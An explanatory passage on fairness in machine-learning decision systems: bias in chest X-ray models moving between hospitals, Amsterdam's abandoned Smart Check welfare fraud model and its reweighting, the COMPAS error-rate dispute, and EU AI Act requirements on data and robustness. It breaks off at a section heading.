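A developer who tests only at the old hospital measures only the first term on the right. One model trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly cleared sick women and sick men there at nearly the same rate. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points that the Stanford results could not have predicted.

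The developer still has to choose a model before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice. They first discarded models whose overall AUROC in Boston was clearly below the best, then used each rule to pick one of the rest. They measured how much larger the chosen model's gap was at a new hospital than the fairest available model's, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, disease and attribute. Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston did worse than choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group. Of the training methods, adversarial training, which is designed to remove that information, gave the smallest gaps outside Boston.

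This is plausible because how a patient's group relates to disease differs from place to place. Fluid around the lungs appeared in 38.6% of the Stanford images but 5.9% of the Spanish ones, so what a model learns about age and fluid at one hospital may be wrong at the other. A model with little information about age carries fewer of these errors to a new hospital. A model that uses age can have equal error rates in Boston only because two effects happen to cancel there.

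The rule needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Only the Boston and Stanford datasets recorded race, so only 8 of the 42 comparisons involved it. The published P-value, below 10⁻⁹³, is too small to come from 42 comparisons and was apparently calculated by treating 1,000 resamplings of them as separate evidence. The researchers also set the decision threshold separately for each dataset, so a change in the gap may come partly from the threshold. Removing information about a group can also do harm when that information matters medically, as sex does for breast cancer.

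Yang and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with other kinds of images. Gaps between age groups were below 2 points for skin images but reached 43 points for a retinal disease. They also found significant gaps in X-ray models that predicted 14 labels at once.

Newer and more general models also have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a model that learns from images and text together. On the Boston X-rays, the model's rate of wrongly clearing sick patients differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. As in the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, groups with more missed disease had fewer false reports of disease.

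### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all patients, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the label. GroupDRO replaces the average with the worst group's loss:

minimise over models θ: the largest L_g(θ) among all groups g,

where L_g(θ) is the average loss of model θ on the training examples from group g. In practice, the algorithm repeatedly measures each group's loss and gives more weight to the groups that are doing badly.

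Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data belong to a minority, and the developer can choose between two models.

| | Loss, majority | Loss, minority | Average, 10% minority | Average, 50% minority | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.130 | 0.250 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.175 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training selects A because its average loss on the training data is lower, while GroupDRO selects B. B also has the lower average loss at any hospital where the minority makes up more than 20% of patients, such as one where it makes up half. B's average loss cannot exceed 0.20 for any mix of patients, because an average of the two groups' losses cannot be higher than the larger one.

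The method requires a list of groups in advance and a group label for every training example. This information is often missing. About 100,000 X-rays in the Boston dataset have no record of race or insurance, because the hospital collected it only for patients in intensive care. The method also doesn't protect groups the developer didn't list, such as older Black women if the list covers only age. Listing every combination soon produces groups with very few patients, since two sexes, five age bands and four racial categories already make 40 groups.

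A large neural network can memorise its training images, which brings its loss on them close to zero in every group, even those in which it will do badly on new patients. The maximum loss over groups is then no longer useful for guiding training. Yang and colleagues limited this problem by checking the worst group's AUROC on held-back images and stopping training when it no longer improved, but that figure is unreliable for a group with only a dozen held-back patients.

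Bad labels in one group can lead GroupDRO to choose a model that is worse for everyone else, because it minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss. Suppose the labels for one group are so often wrong that no model can get that group's loss below 0.30. One model has a loss of 0.31 in that group and 0.10 in the other, and a second has 0.30 in both. GroupDRO chooses the second model, although it triples the other group's loss and lowers the mislabelled group's by only 0.01. Researchers call this levelling down. A developer can detect it by comparing each group's loss with its loss under ordinary training.

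The limit of 0.20 in the example holds only if each group's own loss stays the same. If the new hospital uses a different X-ray machine and B's loss on minority patients rises to 0.35, the limit calculated from the old data no longer holds. In Yang and colleagues' study, this kind of change contributed substantially to the gaps at new hospitals.

### Guarantees for a range of populations

Some researchers try to guarantee fairness for every population within a defined range, rather than testing it on one dataset. The guarantee covers only the changes that range includes.

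Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, allow any change in the mix of groups. In their example, a model gives a positive result to 80% of people in one group and 40% in another. If the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is

0.8·(1 − π) + 0.4·π = 0.8 − 0.4·π.

As π goes from 0 to 1, the rate falls from 80% to 40%. The largest possible change, 40 points, equals the gap between the groups, so limiting the gap also limits how much the overall rate can change under any future mix of the groups. Taturyan and colleagues build their classifier by combining several models, each trained with a different weighting of the groups, to keep this change small.

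The developer does not need to know the future mix of groups, but the guarantee for overall rates assumes that the makeup of each group stays the same, including the share who are ill. A similar guarantee for sensitivity assumes only that the characteristics of the ill people in each group stay the same.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, do the opposite. They hold the mix of groups and outcomes fixed and let the inputs within each group change. Their range contains every population within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed data. This distance is the least average amount by which one would have to move the data points to turn one dataset into the other. A model passes if

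the largest |F(Q)| over all populations Q within distance δ is at most ε,

where F is the fairness gap, δ the size of the range and ε the largest gap that the auditor will accept.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 patients includes 100 ill women and 100 ill men, and the model detects 80 of each. Five of the women it detects are only just above the threshold, and a change of 0.1 in each one's data would put them below it. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, this change is 5 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0005. A range with δ = 0.0005 therefore includes a population in which the model detects 75% of ill women and 80% of ill men. An ordinary audit would show no gap, but this one shows a gap of at least 5 points because it finds models whose equality depends on a few borderline patients.

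The audit assumes that the labels and recorded groups are correct, so it would not detect that radiologists had overlooked disease in one group. Somebody also has to choose δ. It must be large enough for the range to include the new hospital, or the guarantee does not apply there, but if it is too large, hardly any useful model passes. Ehyaei and colleagues provide formulas that account for limited sample size, but no formula can determine how different an unknown hospital will be.

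A move to another hospital usually changes both the mix of patients and the images within each group. Yang and colleagues tested for several kinds of shift between their datasets, including shifts in disease rates and in image features within groups, and found significant shifts of every kind. Neither guarantee would have fully covered a move between those datasets. The guarantees are more useful for smaller changes, such as a gradual change in the population around one hospital.

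A hospital that wants to know whether a model is fair to its own patients therefore has to test it on their data, and retrain it locally if necessary, as some hospitals did with the sepsis alarm. Testing can require a lot of data. If a model misses about 20% of cases, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 confirmed cases in each group. Where 1% of X-rays show the disease, as with pneumonia in the Indiana data, the hospital needs about 25,000 X-rays per group, more than six times as many as Zech and colleagues had from Indiana in total.

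## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare fraud model

Testing a model on local people does not guarantee that it will stay fair to them. Smart Check was a model meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam tested it on the city's own applicants, found that it wrongly flagged too many people with a migration background, and corrected it. When the city ran live applications through the corrected model in 2023, it found that the bias had reversed and abandoned the project.

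Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. A risk model had helped to select the parents, although Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom that led the investigation, says the model's exact role remains unclear. Lighthouse also examined a model that Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to rank its 30,000 welfare recipients. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. By Rotterdam's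 own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection.

Simple rules caused similar harm at the Dutch agency for student grants. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency scored more than 350,000 students by type of education, age and how far they lived from their parents. The scoring put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

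### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or make a home visit. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

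Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one employee in that department checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third person from a different department made the final decision.

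The training data were about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted the labelling was open to subjective interpretation. These were also selective labels, because the data contained only people whom somebody had already found suspicious.

Training a model only on cases that caseworkers chose to investigate can reverse the caseworkers' bias. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make serious errors equally often, but caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion. A smaller share of the investigations of Dutch applicants will then find serious errors. The model will treat the characteristics of Dutch applicants as signs of low risk and flag too many non-Dutch applicants. The city's results fit this explanation, although nobody has tested it. Caseworkers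 were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the original model was more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

### The city's definition of fairness

The city decided that the false positive share, the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged, should be equal across groups. Officials chose this measure because needless investigations harm the people investigated, and they wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected equal precision because they thought precision mainly reflected the model's efficiency.

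Lighthouse Reports wrote tests that the city ran on its own confidential data. Lighthouse published four figures for the original model, and the other three in the table can be calculated from them.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
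| Precision (calculated) | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Base rate (calculated) | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| Sensitivity (calculated) | 44.4% | 59.2% |

For every 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, 209 correctly and 137 wrongly, a precision of 60.4%. The 137 were 25.86% of the applicants who did not need investigating, so 530 did not need it and 470 did. The model found 209 of those 470, or about 44%. Such a high base rate suggests that the figures describe cases selected for investigation, since caseworkers would flag only about 70 of 1,000 ordinary applicants.

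The false positive share shows a smaller difference between the groups than the false positive rate does. The share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, while the rate was 70% higher. A group with a higher base rate has a smaller proportion of blameless people, so the same false positive share means each of them is more likely to be flagged. Even if the share had been 15% in both groups, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

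### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

One formula connects the base rate with precision, sensitivity and the false positive rate. Suppose a group has N people and a base rate p.

1. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N people.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. If precision is 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones.
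3. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged.
4. Dividing that by the (1 − p) × N people who did not need investigating gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × sensitivity.

For the Dutch applicants, this is 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 25.9%, as published.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to show why the measures conflict. If two groups have the same precision and sensitivity, the last two factors are the same for both, so their false positive rates can be equal only if p/(1 − p), and therefore the base rate, is also equal. The exceptions are models that make no wrong flags or no correct ones. With Amsterdam's base rates, equal precision and sensitivity would make the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual ratio of 1.70.

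### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, software from Northpointe that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The journalists took a score of 5 or more as a prediction that a defendant would reoffend, and counted a new arrest as reoffending.

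| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,454 | 3,696 |
| Base rate | 39.4% | 51.4% |
| Precision | 59.1% | 63.0% |
| Sensitivity | 52.3% | 72.0% |
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 44.9% |

ProPublica called the software biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score. Northpointe replied that the score had similar precision for both groups, so a high score meant about the same for each. Both descriptions were accurate. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between groups, a score with equal precision must have unequal false positive rates, unequal sensitivity or both. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for calibration in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers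 had found such conflicts in educational and employment tests decades earlier.

The difference in base rates accounts for only part of the gap. With equal precision and sensitivity, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, but the actual ratio was 1.91. The software also had a higher sensitivity for Black defendants, so it flagged a larger share of both those who reoffended and those who did not.

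Northpointe objected that ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but Chouldechova found that large gaps remained at a higher one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious mistake in how the journalists selected cases, which had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also distorted precision but had little effect on the false positive rate, so ProPublica's main finding held. Even the corrected base rates count arrests, which are an imperfect proxy for crime, so some of the difference between the groups may itself come from bias.

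The measure that should be equal across groups depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for decisions about detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. It suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter more for a screening test that only triggers a second look. Smart Check was formally a screening test, but the second look could mean a stranger searching the applicant's home, so the city had good reason to focus on people wrongly flagged. The false positive rate would have measured the risk to a blameless applicant more directly than the false positive share.

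### Narrowing one gap does not always widen another

The formula rules out complete equality on all three measures, but several of the gaps can shrink at the same time. It therefore does not support Lighthouse's comparison of fairness measures to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

In an example with invented figures, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, with 200 true cases in A and 300 in B. The city raises the threshold for group B only.

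| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 200 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 150 | 80 |
| Precision | 67% | 57% | 67% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 21% | 11% |

All three gaps narrow, and the gap in precision disappears. The remaining gaps cannot all close, because the base rates are 20% and 30%. (A separate threshold for each group may raise legal problems of its own, but the arithmetic would be the same if better data had produced the improvement.)

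In practice, few people would object to a difference of one or two percentage points. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of error rates that remain possible when small differences are allowed. They found many when each measure may differ by up to five points, as long as the base rates differ by less than about 20 points. Amsterdam's base rates differed by 13 points. A model with precisions of 70% for Dutch and 75% for non-Dutch applicants, and sensitivities of 50% and 47%, would have false positive rates of 19% and 23%, so every gap would be within five points.

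However, such a model would have to be considerably more accurate than Smart Check. Bell and colleagues show which combinations are arithmetically possible, and their experiments selected people using outcomes that a real agency would not yet know, so their result does not guarantee that anyone can train the model. Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) offer more practical evidence in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*. By adjusting the outputs of existing models, they improved several conflicting measures at once with little loss of performance.

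Base rates can also change in response to the decision system. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) analyses people who decide whether to follow a rule by weighing the burden of following it against the consequences. In this setting, a system can have both equal error rates and equal precision across two groups, but if following the rule is generally harder for one group, the consequences must differ between them. A welfare office could hardly justify setting different penalties by nationality.

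### Reweighting the past cases

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in what it called the pre-pilot. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, without any consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

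The team then changed how much each past investigation counted in training, a method called reweighting. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / (share of cases with both).

Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 600 of them Western and 400 non-Western, and 530 carry the label "investigation worthy".

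| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 270 | 1.18 | 318 |
| Western, not | 330 | 0.85 | 282 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 260 | 0.82 | 212 |
| Non-Western, not | 140 | 1.34 | 188 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western cases and 65% of the non-Western ones have the label. Afterwards, both shares are 53%. Characteristics that predict the label only because they are related to nationality then no longer help the model predict it. The city's weights went in the same directions as those in the table.

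This correction largely worked at first. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and this gap grew. Amsterdam later said its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

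The gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew. Precision had already been higher for non-Dutch applicants, and flagging fewer of them, presumably only those with the highest scores, would have raised it further. Lighthouse was therefore right that Amsterdam faced a trade-off, though such trade-offs are not universal.

Reweighting makes the label independent of the group in the training data, which pushes the model towards flagging both groups at the same rate but does not directly equalise wrong flags. Ionescu and colleagues measured the side effects in 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. When a minority had the higher base rate, reweighting raised the minority's share of missed cases from 30.7% to 36.8%. This increase made up about three quarters of the apparent improvement in equality. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who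 checked only accuracy would have missed the effect. With decision-tree models, reweighting turned a gap of 0.3 points into a gap of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

Those simulations concern health care, where a missed case means a patient goes without treatment. In a welfare office, a person whose case is missed avoids an investigation but may have a debt to repay later. The simulations still show that reweighting can overshoot even when the labels are accurate and the population has not changed.

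Faulty labels add to the difficulty. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study of hiring data in which equalising the base rates seemed to remove the disparity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

### The 2023 pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. The city had built it to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more. Its flags were right about as often as theirs. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project.

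Published accounts of the pilot differ. According to Lighthouse Reports' methods description, it ran from June to August 2023 and the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had planned to start in March, and a person reviewed each application alongside the model. The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July and says that employees checked every flag, while unflagged applications went through the normal process, where staff could still refer them for investigation. The accounts also differ on the end date. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the city shelved the project in the autumn of 2024.

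If a caseworker reviewed every application, the city could estimate how many problems the model missed. But if staff looked closely only at flagged applications, they could miss errors in the others and count those applications as correct results, making the measured sensitivity too high. The false positive share requires only the number of wrong flags and the size of the group, so the reversal does not depend on which account is right.

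### Why the bias may have reversed

Base-rate shift seems an obvious suspect because the training data contained so many more problem cases than ordinary applications do. Such a shift leaves each group's sensitivity and false positive rate fixed, as *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proves, but it changes the false positive share, because

false positive share = FPR × (1 − p).

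When fewer applicants need investigating, there are more blameless people who could be flagged. Suppose reweighting had brought the false positive share to exactly 15% in both groups at the base rates calculated above, and the base rate then fell to the same level in both.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (fixed) | 28.3% | 37.2% |
| False positive share at base rates of 47% and 60% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
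| False positive share if both base rates fall to 20% | 22.7% | 29.8% |
| False positive share if both fall to 7% | 26.3% | 34.6% |

Base-rate shift alone would therefore have produced more wrong flags in both groups and a new gap against non-Dutch applicants. The pilot did produce more wrong flags in both groups, but the gap was against Dutch applicants. With a base rate of 7% among Dutch applicants, the rate among non-Dutch applicants would have had to stay above 29% to produce that gap. The pre-pilot had already used recent applications. If those were typical, most of the fall in the base rate happened before the correction seemed to work, so the fall explains even less of the pilot's result.

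Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, and that a higher one could easily have reduced the excess flags. If half of the training cases needed investigation, a score of 0.56 meant a risk of about 56% in the training data, but it would mean a risk of only about 9% among applicants with a base rate of 7%. The real drop was probably smaller, since caseworkers found a problem in somewhat less than half of their investigations and the model's flags were right about as often. A low threshold still explains the number of flags well, but it does not explain why the direction of the bias changed, unless the scores of the different groups had also shifted.

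The applicants may have changed. If Dutch applicants in 2023 had more addresses or a more complicated benefit history than those of two years earlier, more applicants who had done nothing wrong would have scored above 0.56. The weights came from past investigations, so they could not adapt, and a correction that suited one set of applicants could have been too strong for another. Fairness failed in a similar way when X-ray models moved to a new hospital. Staff may also have judged the flags differently, because experts in the pre-pilot knew that their decisions had no consequences, while enforcement staff in the pilot were handling real cases. Comparing each group's false positive rate before and during the pilot would help separate these explanations from base-rate shift, which alone would leave that rate unchanged.

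Chance may also have contributed. The table shows how often a gap of 22% or more, in either direction, would appear if the model treated men and women equally, assuming 800 of each.

| False positive share, men | False positive share, women | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.2% | About 16% |
| 15% | 18.3% | About 8% |
| 25% | 30.5% | About 1% |

If wrong flags were fairly rare, the gap between women and men is weak evidence of a real difference. Lighthouse divided the applicants in eight ways, and with that many comparisons at least one sizeable gap is likely to appear by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. If men had truly still been 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged, a sample of this size would show women as 22% more likely at most about 1% of the time.

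The most plausible explanation combines these causes. A low threshold and a lower base rate would explain the extra flags, and a change in the applicants or in how staff judged them, together with a fixed correction, could explain most of the reversal. The pilot was too small to confirm this. The city would have needed about 4,000 applications to have a good chance of detecting a 22% gap when the false positive share is around 15%. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the team needed roughly another 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in enough applications, but the city would have needlessly investigated many more people.

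### Should a city build such a model at all?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought that no technical correction could make Smart Check acceptable. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The larger gap for parents partly confirmed his warning. Smola and Smola prove more generally that a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another, as long as the data of the two groups differ. But a violation in their theorem can be any statistical difference between groups, even one that harms nobody, so the theorem is a stronger argument against certifying a model as fair than against using one.

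De Zwart also objects to judging people by data on past behaviour when their future behaviour cannot be predicted. Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* raises a similar objection to scores like COMPAS, which use the behaviour of other people to infer what the facts about a defendant imply. In Wisconsin v. Loomis, a court therefore ruled that a risk score could not be the decisive factor in a decision about someone's liberty. It noted that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest could score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

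This objection applies less directly to Smart Check, which looked for existing problems in an application that investigators could check. But a blameless applicant could face a home visit because other people with similar assets and addresses had made mistakes. Caseworkers also generalise from experience, but they can point to something in the application that does not make sense. A city could avoid such generalisations by choosing applications at random. Every group would then have the same false positive rate and the same sensitivity on average, but investigators would visit many more blameless people for each problem they found. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant at home.

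The city's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the algorithm was "disproportionate". The formula for precision supports this concern. At a base rate of 3%, a model with a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% would be wrong about roughly six of every seven people it flagged. Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so its precision would have been higher. The city dropped age and several other variables in response to the council's comments. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) later described the council's contribution as "valuable input", although the council had stopped cooperating after six months.

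Amnesty International believes the Dutch government has handled such systems so badly that it might be better to stop using them, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*. Hilde Weerts, who studied these methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, partly agrees, but thinks a carefully built system should be possible in some cases. She doubts it would be worth the expense and suggests that preventing fraud may be a better use of the money. Amsterdam estimates that it spent €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

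Defenders of the project reply that abandoning the model did not remove bias from the process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, points out that the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why an algorithm should have to meet a higher standard than people do. The city should therefore examine its caseworkers as thoroughly as it examined the model. Amsterdam promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times.

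Amsterdam was right to stop Smart Check, given the evidence from the pilot. The model was biased in the same directions as the caseworkers, was no better at finding problems, and sent more people to investigators. The pilot does not show that every such model would fail, but a city that wants to try again should have to show a clear benefit before it experiments on people who depend on welfare and cannot easily refuse to take part.

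De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anyone flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary offer of help rather than an investigation.

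## How the law requires low bias and robustness

Amsterdam had to write its own definition of fairness because no law supplied one. Voluntary frameworks had called for fair and robust systems since 2019, but only in general terms. The OECD's AI principles (2019) call for non-discrimination and equality, and for systems that work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions. The ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, published the same year, ask developers to avoid unfair bias and to build reliable systems with a fallback plan in case something goes wrong. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is more practical. It asks organisations to evaluate bias and document the results, and to record how far a system's performance carries over to conditions unlike those it was developed in. None of the three sets a limit on errors or imposes fines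 for non-compliance.

### Which decision systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 turned many of these aims into duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer, and a city that builds and uses its own welfare model is both. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

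A system is normally high-risk if its use is listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The list includes banks' credit scoring, for example, but not their systems for detecting financial fraud. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to check. Many medical devices fall into this group.

The table applies these rules to the kinds of system discussed so far, as if an organisation used each one in the EU. The dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment to the Act (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026).

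| System | Why it is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring software | Listed use: recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Welfare fraud model | Listed use: public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Police face searches | Listed use: biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| X-ray or sepsis software that needs an outside check as a medical device | Product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless cars | Product law, but under separate vehicle rules | No direct duties on data or robustness |

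Vehicle law is supposed to adopt equivalent requirements "in due course", but the amendment sets no date for this.

Small differences in use can decide whether a system is on the list. According to the European Commission, software that decides who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, even if it only sends invitations. Software that identifies people who need preventive care is not high-risk, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise patients or influence their access to care. A health risk score that ranks patients for a limited number of places would not meet that condition. But this item covers only systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so it might not apply to a private hospital.

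A listed system can also avoid the duties if it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work that a person has already completed, as William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains. A system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Amsterdam's Smart Check would not have qualified, even if the city had argued that it only helped prepare a human decision, because the model scored applicants on their personal characteristics, which is profiling. The European Commission also refuses the exemption to recruitment software whose recommendations affect which candidates employers see.

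### What the Act requires of the data

European Commission's *Article 10* sets out the duties on data for training and testing. Several of them correspond closely to failures in earlier sections:

- Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The developer of the health risk score would have had to write down that cost stood for the need for care.
- They must examine the data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. The Act singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when police patrols produce the arrests that train the next forecast.
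- The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
- The data must reflect the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work, to the extent that its purpose requires. A pneumonia model trained at one hospital and sold to another with different machines and patients could fall short here.

A provider can complete all the documentation and still have a biased label, because writing down an assumption does not make it true. Representative data can also contain too few minority cases for a fairness test. Suppose 5% of patients belong to a minority and 2% of each group is ill. A representative sample of 10,000 patients then contains only 10 ill minority patients. If the model misses one in five such patients on average, the test still has about a one in nine chance of showing no misses. The provider therefore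 needs extra cases from the minority, and Article 10 allows this because a combination of datasets may meet its requirements.

### Accuracy and robustness without a number

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are among the permitted ways to achieve this. The article covers deliberate attacks separately, under cybersecurity.

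It also contains a rule on feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after sale, its provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The rule does not clearly cover a model that stays fixed for a year before its developer trains a replacement on decisions the model influenced. This also creates a feedback loop, but the provider would have to catch it through the data checks in Article 10.

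Neither article sets a maximum error rate, a maximum gap between groups or a minimum performance under distribution shift. The preamble states only that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*). The Act also does not clearly define accuracy or robustness, according to aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*.

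The British police's face search has a much higher false positive rate for Black women than for white women. The Act would require the provider of such a system in the EU to look for this gap and address it, but the Act doesn't specify how small the gap must be or how many missed matches the provider may accept to reduce it.

There are good reasons not to set a single numerical threshold in a law that covers both exams and asylum claims. A false positive rate of 10% may be tolerable when an error leads to a second look at an X-ray, but not when it leads to a police visit. People also disagree about which measure to use, because a model generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision across groups with different base rates. A fixed number would also soon be out of date, whereas the state of the art rises as developers build better systems.

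This flexibility leaves providers largely to judge their own systems. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. For hiring or welfare software, the provider decides what is appropriate, documents its reasons and declares that the system complies. In the instructions for use, it must state the system's accuracy and the metric used to measure it. Article 13 also requires the provider to state the level of robustness it tested and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups. Buyers can compare these figures if competing vendors chose the same metric.

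### Monitoring after sale

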